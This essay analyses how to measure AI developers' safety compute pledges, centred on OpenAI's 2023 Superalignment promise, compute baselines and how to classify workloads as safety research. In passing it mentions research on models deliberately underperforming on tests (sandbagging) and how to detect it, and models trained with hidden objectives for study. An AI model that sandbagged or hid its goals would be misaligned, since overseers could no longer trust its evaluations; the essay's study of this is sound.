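Denain and Wu count a base model only once, which is the right choice for calculating a share. This matters for models such as OpenAI's o1 family of reasoning models, which Epoch AI presumes were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with additional training of between 1 and 30 percent of the original compute. The Commission's guidelines also cover reuse: a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

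A safety commitment stated as a share of compute needs a total that counts each chip-hour once. Legal definitions don't provide one, even though their wording has already been debated. Legal thresholds identify individual models that may be dangerous, so it makes sense to include the compute of the models each one came from. Adding those figures together can count the same chip-hours more than once.

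A regulator might exclude safety work from the compute total used for a threshold, because counting it would give developers a reason to do less of it. If the same total were used to calculate a share, safety compute would be in the numerator but not the denominator. A developer that used 20 units of compute on safety and 80 on everything else would then report 25 percent instead of 20.

### All research compute

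Most of these disputes disappear if the base is all the compute used to develop models, because it no longer matters whether a run was final or experimental, or whether it succeeded. Safety teams also usually compete for this pool, and a company's accountants already have to estimate it. Share prospectuses sometimes show how much compute goes to development, as with MiniMax and Z.ai. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a similar split in Anthropic's prospectus for the first half of 2026.

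Public accounts are much less helpful for a laboratory inside a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 under "Alphabet-level activities". Epoch AI believes most of this went on AI research, but the figure also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs, and it doesn't separate chips from salaries. If Google published the percentage of Google DeepMind's research compute that goes to safety, outsiders would have almost nothing to check it against.

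The weak point of this base is that it leaves out a fast-growing part of a developer's research if the developer records the compute its researchers use to run AI agents as inference. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Customer prices include a profit margin, so the cost to OpenAI is probably lower.

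Safety's share would then look too high, unless the safety team used agents as heavily as everyone else and the company left out that use too. A developer might spend $5 billion on research, including $500 million on safety, and another $1 billion on agents for its researchers. If the safety team accounts for $50 million of the agent spending, safety's share is 10 percent without agents and 9.2 percent with them. That difference is small, but it wouldn't stay small for long at the growth rate Epoch AI found.

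### The whole fleet

A company that reports safety compute as a share of its whole fleet doesn't have to sort its work into training, research and customer service, but it must decide which chips to count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so a share of only the chips they own would not be useful. For DeepMind, counting every chip Google owns would make the total too large.

Epoch AI's methodology of September 2026 counts the computing capacity available to each developer for AI research and for running its models, whether the developer rents the chips or gets them from a parent company. The count includes chips the developer leaves idle but not chips the parent rents to someone else.

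Epoch AI used chip sales to estimate that Google owned chips equal to about 4.98 million H100s at the end of 2025. Newly delivered chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch estimated that 69 percent of this capacity, or 3.42 million H100 equivalents, was in operation. It then had to work out how much of that was for DeepMind, including what was used to run DeepMind's models.

Google's finance chief has said about half the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that 35 percent of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models, mostly for business customers, and that DeepMind accounts for 57 percent of the other half. Together these shares come to 46 percent of the operating fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

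Epoch AI calls this "significant guesswork" and puts the laboratory's share between 32 and 67 percent. Even the finance chief's statement is ambiguous, since nobody outside Google knows whether the half refers to power, money or computing capacity. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of Google's total capacity. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's figure, because adding the compute for consumer products would leave little or nothing for Google's other AI systems.

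Suppose DeepMind had given a safety team 50,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This number is invented, but the compute totals used to calculate the team's share come from Epoch AI.

| Base | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Safety team's share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips Google owned | 4.98 million | 1.0% |
| All its chips in operation | 3.42 million | 1.5% |
| DeepMind's compute, high estimate | 2.55 million | 2.0% |
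| DeepMind's compute, central estimate | 1.58 million | 3.2% |
| DeepMind's compute, low estimate | 1.01 million | 5.0% |

A critic could use the first row, and Google could use the last. DeepMind's own compute is the better base because DeepMind can't assign chips that Google has rented to other companies or uses to rank advertisements. But Google's management decides how much compute DeepMind gets, so a promise by Google rather than DeepMind could reasonably apply to all the compute Google controls.

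Meta has a similar split between its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had about half of Meta's own operating chips at the end of 2025, but the share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

SpaceX, which owns xAI (now SpaceXAI), had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centres by mid-2026. It rented some of them to Anthropic in the Colossus 1 deal, leaving around 1.1 million for its own laboratory. Both companies could include the rented chips in their fleets if SpaceX counted the chips it owns and Anthropic counted the chips it uses.

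Estimates of fleet size differ even for OpenAI, which Epoch AI notes is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over several years, as electrical power. Epoch AI converts that power to chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales, and it makes a separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending. The two methods give similar totals for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000, so a safety team with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have had 5.2 percent of the fleet by the first method and 4.0 percent by the second.

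OpenAI's power figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI counts such compute in a developer's fleet only if the developer pays for it. It therefore includes the compute that cloud companies use to offer Claude to their customers, which Anthropic pays for. It leaves out the compute for Microsoft's versions of OpenAI's products, because until 2026 OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from them and didn't pay for the compute. The choice can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. If including hosted models raised the total by 25 percent, a safety share of 5 percent would fall to 4 percent. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promised safety research 5 percent of the compute they paid for, Anthropic would be promising more, because its total includes the hosted models.

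### When customers use more of the fleet

The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers varies widely between companies. The table shows what 10 percent of each company's research compute would be as a share of its total compute. The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's estimates above, and the others come from its breakdown of company spending.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | 10 percent of research as a share of all compute |
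|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 9.5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 7.4% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 6.0% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8.3 billion | 4.9% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents, and Anthropic's come from press reports. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference cost from a reported profit margin, which in effect treats everything Anthropic spent on serving customers as compute. The actual cost of the chips may have been somewhat lower.

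The two OpenAI rows show that a safety team's compute can grow while its share of all compute shrinks. A team given a tenth of research compute would have had $500 million of it in 2024 and $800 million in 2025, an increase of 60 percent. Its share of all compute would have fallen by a third, from 7.4 to 4.9 percent, because spending on inference more than quadrupled. To keep its 7.4 percent share, the team would have needed $1.2 billion in 2025, or 15 percent of research compute.

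Whether the fall matters depends on what the share is meant to measure. If the concern is that safety research will lag behind research that makes models more capable, the team has kept pace, as its share of research compute correctly shows. But more customers also mean more chances for a model to do harm, and their revenue helps pay for the next round of research. Someone who thinks safety work should grow with the whole company would therefore measure its share of the fleet's compute and consider the fall real.

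Safety's share of the whole fleet can also stay the same while its share of research compute falls. A developer might have 100 units of compute, half for customers and half for research, including 5 for safety. If it moves 20 units from customers to training a more capable model, safety still has 5 percent of the fleet, but its share of research compute, now 70 units, drops from 10 to about 7 percent.

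Anthropic's overall split may have shifted in this way. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took about 40 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025, while Downing reports that it took less than a third of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026. The two figures come from different kinds of source, so part of the change may be due to accounting. If the shift is real, a safety team at Anthropic with a constant share of the fleet would have had a shrinking share of the research compute.

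## "Secured to date" and "over four years": baseline dates and windows

The shares compared so far divide safety compute by total compute for the same period. OpenAI's 2023 pledge mixes periods. In July 2023, the company promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be delivered over four years, and it kept adding chips during that time. If a fleet quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly has, 20 percent of the starting fleet is less than 1 percent of the company's total compute over those four years.

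### Fixed and moving bases

A company with a fixed base measures its total once, on a baseline date. If it has 10,000 chips that day and promises 20 percent of them to safety research, it owes 2,000 chips, even after its fleet grows to 100,000. With a moving base, it applies the percentage to its current total, so it would owe 20,000 chips when the fleet reached 100,000.

The baseline date can matter as much as the percentage. If a company's fleet quadruples in a year, it doubles in about six months, so promising 20 percent of the fleet in July commits the company to as many chips as promising 10 percent the following January. Because the promised number of chips is fixed, the safety team's share of the growing fleet also halves about every six months.

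If OpenAI's capacity starts at 1 unit in July 2023 and quadruples every July, it is 1 unit in the first year, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 64 in the fourth. The four years total 85 capacity-years, where one capacity-year is the compute the July 2023 fleet provides in a year.

On a generous reading of a fixed base, 20 percent of the original fleet runs for all four years and supplies 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 capacity-years, or 0.9 percent of the total. One of the people Kahn interviewed for Fortune mentioned a much lower reading, 5 percent a year for four years, which comes to 0.2 capacity-years if it means 5 percent of the July 2023 fleet. A promise of 20 percent of the fleet as it grew would have come to 17 capacity-years, 85 times the lower reading.

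| Promise | Owed if the fleet quadruples yearly (capacity-years) | Share of all compute | Owed if the fleet triples yearly (capacity-years) | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the fleet as it grows | 17 | 20% | 8 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet, running all four years | 0.8 | 0.94% | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 fleet each year | 0.2 | 0.24% | 0.2 | 0.5% |

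With threefold growth the fleet goes 1, 3, 9, 27, for a total of 40. In general, a fleet that multiplies by *g* every year supplies (*g*ᵀ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1) capacity-years over T years. A company that keeps a fraction *p* of its original fleet on safety research for the whole period supplies *p* × T, so

**share = *p* × T × (*g* − 1) ÷ (*g*ᵀ − 1)**

Even if the fleet only doubles each year, the 20 percent becomes 5.3 percent over four years. At 50 percent growth a year, which would be slow for this industry, it becomes about 10 percent.

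The formula also makes the fixed base look more favorable than it should, because it assumes the fleet stays the same size for a year and then grows all at once, while real fleets grow throughout the year. With smooth growth, the (*g* − 1) in the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *g*, and the generous reading falls to 0.43 percent for fourfold growth and 1.1 percent for threefold growth, about half the figures in the table.

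### How fast OpenAI's fleet grew

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI takes these as year-end figures and has converted them to H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Growth in capacity over the year | 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet, as a share of capacity |
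|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | not known | 10% |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 3.7-fold | 2.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold | 0.6% |

The last column depends on the size of OpenAI's fleet in July 2023, which OpenAI has never published. If the fleet was already quadrupling every year, it had about half its year-end capacity in July, or about 51,500 H100-equivalents. Twenty percent of that is 10,300. If the fleet barely grew in the second half of 2023, the July figure was closer to 103,000, and every percentage in the column doubles.

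Rounding makes the early growth rate uncertain. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to 50 megawatts in each of OpenAI's figures, which is small relative to 1.9 gigawatts but a quarter of 0.2 gigawatts. Power could therefore have grown anywhere from about 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold during 2024. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an April 2026 memo to OpenAI's investors that contains the same three figures, but this is not independent confirmation, because the figures again come from OpenAI, which wrote the memo to show investors that it was ahead of a rival.

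Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is a better check. It puts growth during 2025 at about 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold. Threefold and fourfold growth are therefore reasonable lower and upper guesses. With either one, the generous reading of the pledge comes to around 1 percent or less.

The New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's compute was 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI's fleet had probably reached about 170,000 H100-equivalents by May 2024, when the company disbanded the team. By then, 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet would have been about 6 percent of the fleet. If the reported 1 to 2 percent was a share of the spring 2024 fleet, it was equivalent to 3 to 7 percent of the July 2023 fleet, which is far short of 20 percent but close to the reading of 5 percent a year. Comparing the 1 to 2 percent directly with the 5 percent may therefore overstate the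 shortfall.

Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still described the company's compute spending as tripling annually. That May, Epoch AI had cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and thought this would roughly quadruple its computing capacity again. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents.

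If OpenAI's fleet keeps quadrupling until the pledge's four years end in July 2027, the company will have had about 10 million H100-equivalent-years of compute in total. The 10,300 chips, running throughout, would supply 41,200 of those H100-equivalent-years, or 0.4 percent. The share through the end of 2025, which can be calculated without a forecast, is 2.2 percent.

Growth may well slow. According to Quartz (2026), the investor memo projected capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power, down from threefold. Global chip production also limits growth. Epoch AI reported in October that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a slowdown would come too late to raise the percentage much. Even if OpenAI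 added no chips in the first half of 2027, the percentage would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5.

### What OpenAI had secured

In all of these sums, "secured" means running. The word could also cover capacity that OpenAI had paid for but not yet used, or that a supplier had agreed to deliver later. Including such capacity can make the base several times larger for a company that signs contracts years ahead.

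OpenAI later used "securing" to include capacity that was under contract but not yet running. In January 2025 it committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, and OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced on 29 April 2026 that it had already passed that goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that the company had signed contracts for that much. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found about 0.6 gigawatts operating, out of more than 9 planned, across the seven American sites of Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. All of the operating capacity was at Abilene in Texas.

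If OpenAI had repeated its 2023 pledge that April in the same words, 20 percent of the compute "secured to date" would have been at least 2 gigawatts with contracted compute included, which is more than its entire fleet at the end of 2025. Counting only the chips running at the end of 2025, it would have been about 0.4 gigawatts.

The contract figure can also jump in a day. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased another 10-gigawatt campus in August 2026. If April's count included none of that capacity, a pledge made the day after the lease would have promised twice as much as one made the day before, even though no new chips had been switched on.

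Contracts vary in how firm they are. An OpenAI graphic that Converge Digest described in April 2026 separates 1.9 gigawatts of available compute from a 10-gigawatt commitment and more than 8 gigawatts "identified". Kim reports that OpenAI also had "line of sight" on a further 14 gigawatts. Fortune (2025) had written the previous November that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to deploying 30 gigawatts, three times what it had under contract in the United States five months later. When OpenAI and Nvidia announced in September 2025 that they would develop 10 gigawatts together, they did not say over what period, as Gardizy (2025) noted. Calling that capacity "secured" would be a stretch, though the word's meaning allows it.

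Contracted compute also complicates a pledge with a window, because some of it arrives after the window closes. According to the trade publication Capacity, OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. Suppose a developer with only that contract had pledged, at the end of 2025, 20 percent of its secured compute over four years. Twenty percent of the whole contract is $60 billion, but only three of the contract's five years fall inside the window, and 20 percent of the payments for those years is $36 billion.

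None of this proves what Sutskever and Leike meant in July 2023. They were researchers announcing a research team, and OpenAI bought much less compute then. Friar writes that around January 2023 the company relied on a single compute provider. That provider, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's main investor, and it kept a right of first refusal over the company's compute until October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*.

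That arrangement makes it hard to separate the compute OpenAI had from the compute it expected. If Microsoft had given OpenAI cloud credit as part of an investment, OpenAI might have counted the unspent credit as secured. Or Microsoft might have promised particular clusters that were still under construction, and OpenAI's leaders would have known roughly when each would be ready. A right of first refusal doesn't show whether compute was secured, because it gives the supplier the first chance to sell without obliging the supplier to deliver anything.

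Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows how many chips OpenAI was running in July 2023, how much more Microsoft had agreed to supply, or by when. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the two researchers had a particular total in mind. Even if the company did fix a baseline, outsiders can't look it up because OpenAI hasn't published it.

### The argument over "to date"

Readers disagreed about the base within days of the announcement, and the press split in the same way. One commentator pointed out that 20 percent of the compute secured to date is different from 20 percent of all future compute, since OpenAI's capacity was bound to grow, but still thought the amount was far larger than anyone had expected. Another reader replied that the pledge almost certainly meant 20 percent of everything OpenAI would have for the next four years, unless the company ended up with more than it was then projecting.

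The second reader's view is more reasonable than it seems, because it treats "secured" as including everything OpenAI had arranged through 2027. Friar confirms that good compute takes "commitments made years in advance". If OpenAI had already arranged four years of capacity by July 2023, then 20 percent of the compute it had secured was nearly the same as 20 percent of the compute it would have over those years.

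This was probably not true in practice. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, and OpenAI signed its large contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave the same year. Most of the compute it will run by July 2027 probably comes from deals it made after the pledge.

The reader's exception for unexpected growth accounts for most of the shortfall from 20 percent. If Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023 to double OpenAI's capacity every year, OpenAI would have secured 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 capacity-years, and 20 percent of that is 3. Those 3 capacity-years are 3.5 percent of the total for a fleet that actually quadrupled every year. That is almost four times the share under the reading that counts only running chips, but still far below 20 percent.

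OpenAI could easily have settled the matter when it answered the senators in 2024. Kwon's letter refers to "the computing resources we had secured", and the past tense suggests a fixed base. This is closer to the 2023 wording than Altman's shorter post, which left those words out. But Kwon did not tell the senators that their question had described a much larger promise than the one OpenAI was confirming. One critic complained at the time that the sentence was close to the most misleading way to put it, and that a company whose announcement had confused most people should have cleared up the confusion. That criticism seems right, since a single clause giving the date would have been enough.

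### Delivering late

"Over the next four years" sets an end date and nothing else. Without a minimum for each year, OpenAI can fall behind for three years and still deliver the full amount in the fourth, so nobody can show that it has broken the promise until shortly before July 2027. (If the promise was to keep 20 percent of the original fleet running throughout, OpenAI broke it at the first shortfall. The announcement doesn't say which it was.)

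Growth lets a company deliver the promised compute late and in little time. In the fourfold example, the fleet in the final year is 64 times its original size. To supply 0.8 capacity-years, a company could wait until the last week, then give safety researchers its whole fleet for four and a half days. More plausibly, it could give them a tenth of the fleet for the last month and a half. On the 5-percent-a-year reading, a little over a day of the whole fleet would be enough.

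The estimates of OpenAI's actual fleet support the same conclusion. If the company had delivered nothing that counted towards the pledge by December 2026, it would still have to deliver 41,200 H100-equivalent-years on the generous reading, with about seven months left. That would take around 70,000 H100-equivalents running from then until July, or 1 percent of the 7 million it may have by the end of the year.

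So OpenAI can very probably keep the fixed-base pledge if it wants to, regardless of what happened before. But safety researchers may not be able to make good use of the compute at such short notice, because training runs need months of preparation and repeating an experiment just to use spare chips teaches them little. Running a large number of AI agents on alignment research, as Sutskever and Leike had planned, could use the compute more easily.

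Front-loading is harder for the company. To supply 0.8 capacity-years in the first year, OpenAI would have had to give up four-fifths of its chips and more or less stop serving ChatGPT. On the stingier reading, though, the total commitment is only 0.2 capacity-years, or 20 percent of the first year's compute. OpenAI could have met it by giving the Superalignment team a fifth of its chips for one year and nothing afterward. For as long as it existed, the team would then have had as many chips as most readers of the announcement expected.

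### Is early compute worth more?

One argument for waiting is that compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a computation costs less than half as much after three years. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024.

Who gains from falling prices depends on the unit of the pledge. A company that owes its safety team a fixed number of chip-hours can save money by buying them later, while a team that is owed a fixed sum of money gets more chip-hours by waiting. OpenAI promised a share of its compute, so any saving would go to OpenAI. The saving isn't guaranteed, because rental prices rose in 2026 and a company that had delayed its purchases until then would have lost part of it.

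Later compute may also do more useful work, apart from its price, because the world's capacity for running AI agents has been growing faster than its raw computing capacity. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example. The company changed how GPT-5.6 Sol kept track of its reasoning and context, without changing the model itself. The model's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while it wrote a sixth as much text. A safety team that uses AI agents for research would gain from improvements like these. With later compute, it would also be studying models closer to the ones it worries about. Researchers may have learned mainly about the quirks of 2023's models from some of the experiments they ran that year.

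The argument for providing compute early is that safety research results may be needed soon, since OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. If a method is discovered in June 2027, using compute delivered that spring, rather than in 2024, it comes too late to shape any of the models the company released in between.

Research also has to happen in order. A team runs an experiment, thinks about the result and designs the next one. It can't do four years of this in the last three months, even with 16 times as many chips. Early failures also save compute that the team would otherwise waste on the same idea later at a larger scale.

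Early compute is also large relative to what everyone else is using. The 10,300 H100-equivalents estimated above equal almost two-thirds of the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known training runs when the model was released in 2024. A safety team with that many chips could have trained models close to the frontier at the time and studied how they went wrong. By the end of 2025, the same capacity was 0.6 percent of OpenAI's fleet, and models trained with it would have been small compared with the company's best.

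Compute scheduled for late in the window may also never arrive. Companies change their leaders and priorities, and researchers who can't run their experiments find other jobs. The Superalignment team was gone after ten months, and a team that ends that early never gets the compute scheduled for the fourth year.

Both arguments have merit, and the Superalignment team's plan did favour having most of its compute late. But the plan does not justify turning down experiments that were ready to run in the first year, which Kahn's sources say happened. Five percent of OpenAI's 2023 fleet was only about 2,600 H100-equivalents, if the fleet was as large as Epoch AI's figures suggest.

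### For and against a fixed base

Defenders of a fixed base usually argue that a company can only promise what it has. In July 2023 nobody knew how large OpenAI would become. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the 10,300 H100-equivalents would have cost about $270 million a year. That was a lot for a company with annualised revenue of $2 billion, but OpenAI could have budgeted for it. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and twenty percent of that is $10 billion, more than its annualised revenue two years earlier.

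A prudent board might refuse to make the second kind of promise. Friar describes OpenAI's approach to its suppliers similarly, as committing capital in stages to avoid "locking in more of the future than the market has earned".

This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a promise of a moving share never requires chips the company lacks. If OpenAI had failed to grow, the amount of compute it had promised would have stayed small too. The stronger objection is that a moving base restricts how a company can use chips it hasn't bought yet to serve future customers, while it competes with rivals who have made no such promise. That is a serious restriction, but most people would take a promise of 20 percent to involve it.

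A fixed base gives the safety team a definite quantity to plan around, which the team keeps even if the company shrinks or loses a supplier. An auditor would also need to establish the base only once. OpenAI gave up most of these advantages by never publishing the size of its base.

The main drawback of a fixed base is that the safety team's share of current compute can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. When the senators wrote to Altman in July 2024, they were still asking about 20 percent, but 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet was only about 5 percent of what OpenAI was running. OpenAI could get there in a year by leaving the team's allocation alone and buying more chips for everyone else. A company that had promised a share of its current fleet would have to decide to cut it from 20 percent to 5, and its safety researchers would notice the missing chips.

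## Which workloads count as safety research

An AI developer's cluster records who submitted each job, which chips it used and for how long, but not whether it was safety research. Someone at the company has to decide that, and can use the team that ran the job, the label on its project, the purpose its owner gives, or its results.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), the closest work on this problem, tries to define work that makes models more capable, so that a law or a voluntary commitment could limit the compute it gets. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that lets reasonable experts agree on how to classify most activities and that holds up when companies reframe their work to get around it. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A company that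 has promised safety compute has the same incentive to reframe its work, so a strict reader of the promise would leave doubtful jobs out of the safety total.

Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how a definition treats activities that use hardly any compute. One training run can use more compute than thousands of tests, so a company could classify its largest jobs carefully and the rest roughly.

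### Four ways to classify a job

The quickest method is to count by team. The company lists its safety teams and adds up the chip-hours logged to their accounts. This works well when an alignment team trains a model with a hidden objective for its own experiments, because the whole job belongs to the team and nobody has to judge its content. But the method misses the compute a product team uses to test a new model for hacking skills, and it includes the compute a safety team uses to make the chatbot more pleasant to talk to. A reorganisation can also change the figure suddenly. After OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, a count by team would have included none of their compute, even if they had all continued the same experiment.

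A company can use project labels to count safety research done by different teams. Whoever submits a computing job tags it with a project, the company decides once which projects are safety research, and software adds up the hours. This suits testing before a release, when engineers from several teams may run evaluations under one project code. But people choose labels for many reasons, and they often keep an old one after a project has changed direction. The tags on OpenAI's news page sort articles, not computing jobs, but they show how odd the results can be. In October 2026 the company put the tag "Safety" on posts about protections for teenagers and about disrupting "false front" operations. It put "Security" on a post about detecting misalignment in frontier models, which is much closer to what the Superalignment team worked on. If OpenAI tagged its computing jobs the same way, a count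 of "Safety" jobs would leave out the misalignment work.

A company can classify workloads by purpose by asking the owner of each job what the job is for and having a reviewer or an AI classifier sort the answers. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag jobs submitted to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. Anthropic also had to sort its workloads for the compute estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Purpose is the right test for failed experiments, because someone who tests a way of detecting deception and finds that it doesn't work has still done safety research.

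A job's stated purpose is less useful for classifying it when the job can honestly be described in two ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved in new ways when staff used it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. An engineer could truthfully have called that training either safety work or product improvement, and would probably call it safety work at a company with a safety target to meet.

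The company can instead classify a job after seeing what it produced. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict version of this test for capabilities research. Companies would log all their jobs and classify any work that improved capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. This test catches a project that began as safety research and ended as a cheaper way to train the product. But it works poorly for failed projects, because a team that spends months ruling out an alignment method may have nothing to show a reviewer. Other projects' results may not be clear for a year, long after the company has published its share for the quarter.

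Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. AI Futures Project, whose blog carries their proposal, had already suggested a way to avoid having to decide what counts at all in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work.

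The group warns that if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant. It would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, for example, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Publication also doesn't prove that research is useful, so compute spent on a harmless study that helps no one could still count.

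The four methods can give quite different totals. Oxbow, the invented developer, has 10,000 chip-years of research compute, including 600 for its safety team. Suppose the team uses 50 of the 600 to tune the product and 150 on experiments that produce no useful results. Other teams use 200 chip-years for safety evaluations and 200 for teaching the product to refuse harmful requests. The safety team's AI agents use another 80, which Oxbow charges to a shared account.

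| Method | What Oxbow counts | Chip-years | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | The safety team's whole quota | 600 | 6.0% |
| Project label | The team's safety projects (550) and the evaluations (200) | 750 | 7.5% |
| Stated purpose | The same, plus refusal training (200) and the team's agents (80) | 1,030 | 10.3% |
| Output | The same, minus the experiments that led nowhere (150) | 880 | 8.8% |

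Purpose is the criterion that best fits the idea of research, since an experiment is safety research if its owner ran it to learn something about safety, regardless of the owner's team or the result. It is also the easiest criterion to abuse, so someone other than the owner has to check a sample of the jobs. Looking at what the jobs produced is a good way to do that.

### Hard cases

The table shows how each method would treat five kinds of work that are hard to classify.

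| Workload | Team | Project label | Stated purpose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training by a product team | Left out | Left out, if the project has the product's name | Could go either way | Partly safety |
| A safety team's tests for hacking skills | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless they leave a more capable model |
| A safety team's interpretability work on the company's main model | Analysis counted | Analysis counted | Analysis counted | Analysis counted, if it finds something |
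| Safety tasks in a final training run | Left out | Left out | Part of the run | Part of the run |
| AI agents working for a safety researcher | Counted, if charged to the team | Counted, if they inherit the label | Counted | Counted, if they find something |

In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well. People tend to prefer answers that are correct and useful and that don't help anyone commit a crime. Training on this single score can therefore make the model both more useful and safer, and no part of the run is devoted to safety alone. A company that classifies whole jobs must either count the entire run as safety research or exclude it.

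A company that tests whether its model can break into computers is plainly studying a risk, but some evaluations of dangerous capabilities are harder to classify because evaluators have to improve a model to find out how dangerous it could become. AI Futures Project, for instance, worries that companies might make their models deliberately underperform in tests of AI research skills, and suggests detecting this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks. This safety test would involve training a model to be better at AI research. Counting that as safety research seems fair if the evaluators delete the improved model afterwards. If the company goes on to use it, the compute served both safety research and capability development.

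Interpretability researchers usually study a model that the company trained to sell. If training it took 1,000 units of compute and analysing it takes 5, safety research used 5, because the company would have trained the model anyway. If ten safety projects studied the model and its training were counted for each, the total would include 10,000 units for training that used only 1,000. When the safety team trains a model specially for its research, all of that training counts. Sometimes the team asks for a change to a commercial run, such as repeating part of it with different data, and then only the repeated part should count.

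Safety training in a final training run may consist of a few thousand tasks mixed in with many more on programming or mathematics, so a count by team or project usually misses it. It is also doubtful that this training is research, because the developer is applying a known method to a product. Developing the method was research, including the trial runs that compared versions of it, but applying it belongs in a wider category of safety compute.

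AI agents make ownership harder to trace. A safety researcher might ask an agent to investigate a problem, and the agent might use 2 units of compute for its own reasoning and start experiments that use 40. If 10 of those 40 units go to repairing training code that the whole company uses, a strict count attributes 32 units to safety research instead of 42. Dean and Larsen propose that the log for each research job record its owner, the agent that started it and any further agents or jobs that it started. A reviewer could then trace the work back to the researcher's request. Without those records, the company might not know whom the experiments were for.

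In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research and development made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories can overlap because AI agents can do safety work.

### Research and safeguards in operation

A filter that screens customers' conversations protects people but doesn't necessarily produce new knowledge. It also needs more compute as the business grows, whereas research can continue at the same level however many customers the company has. Research results may also help with future models.

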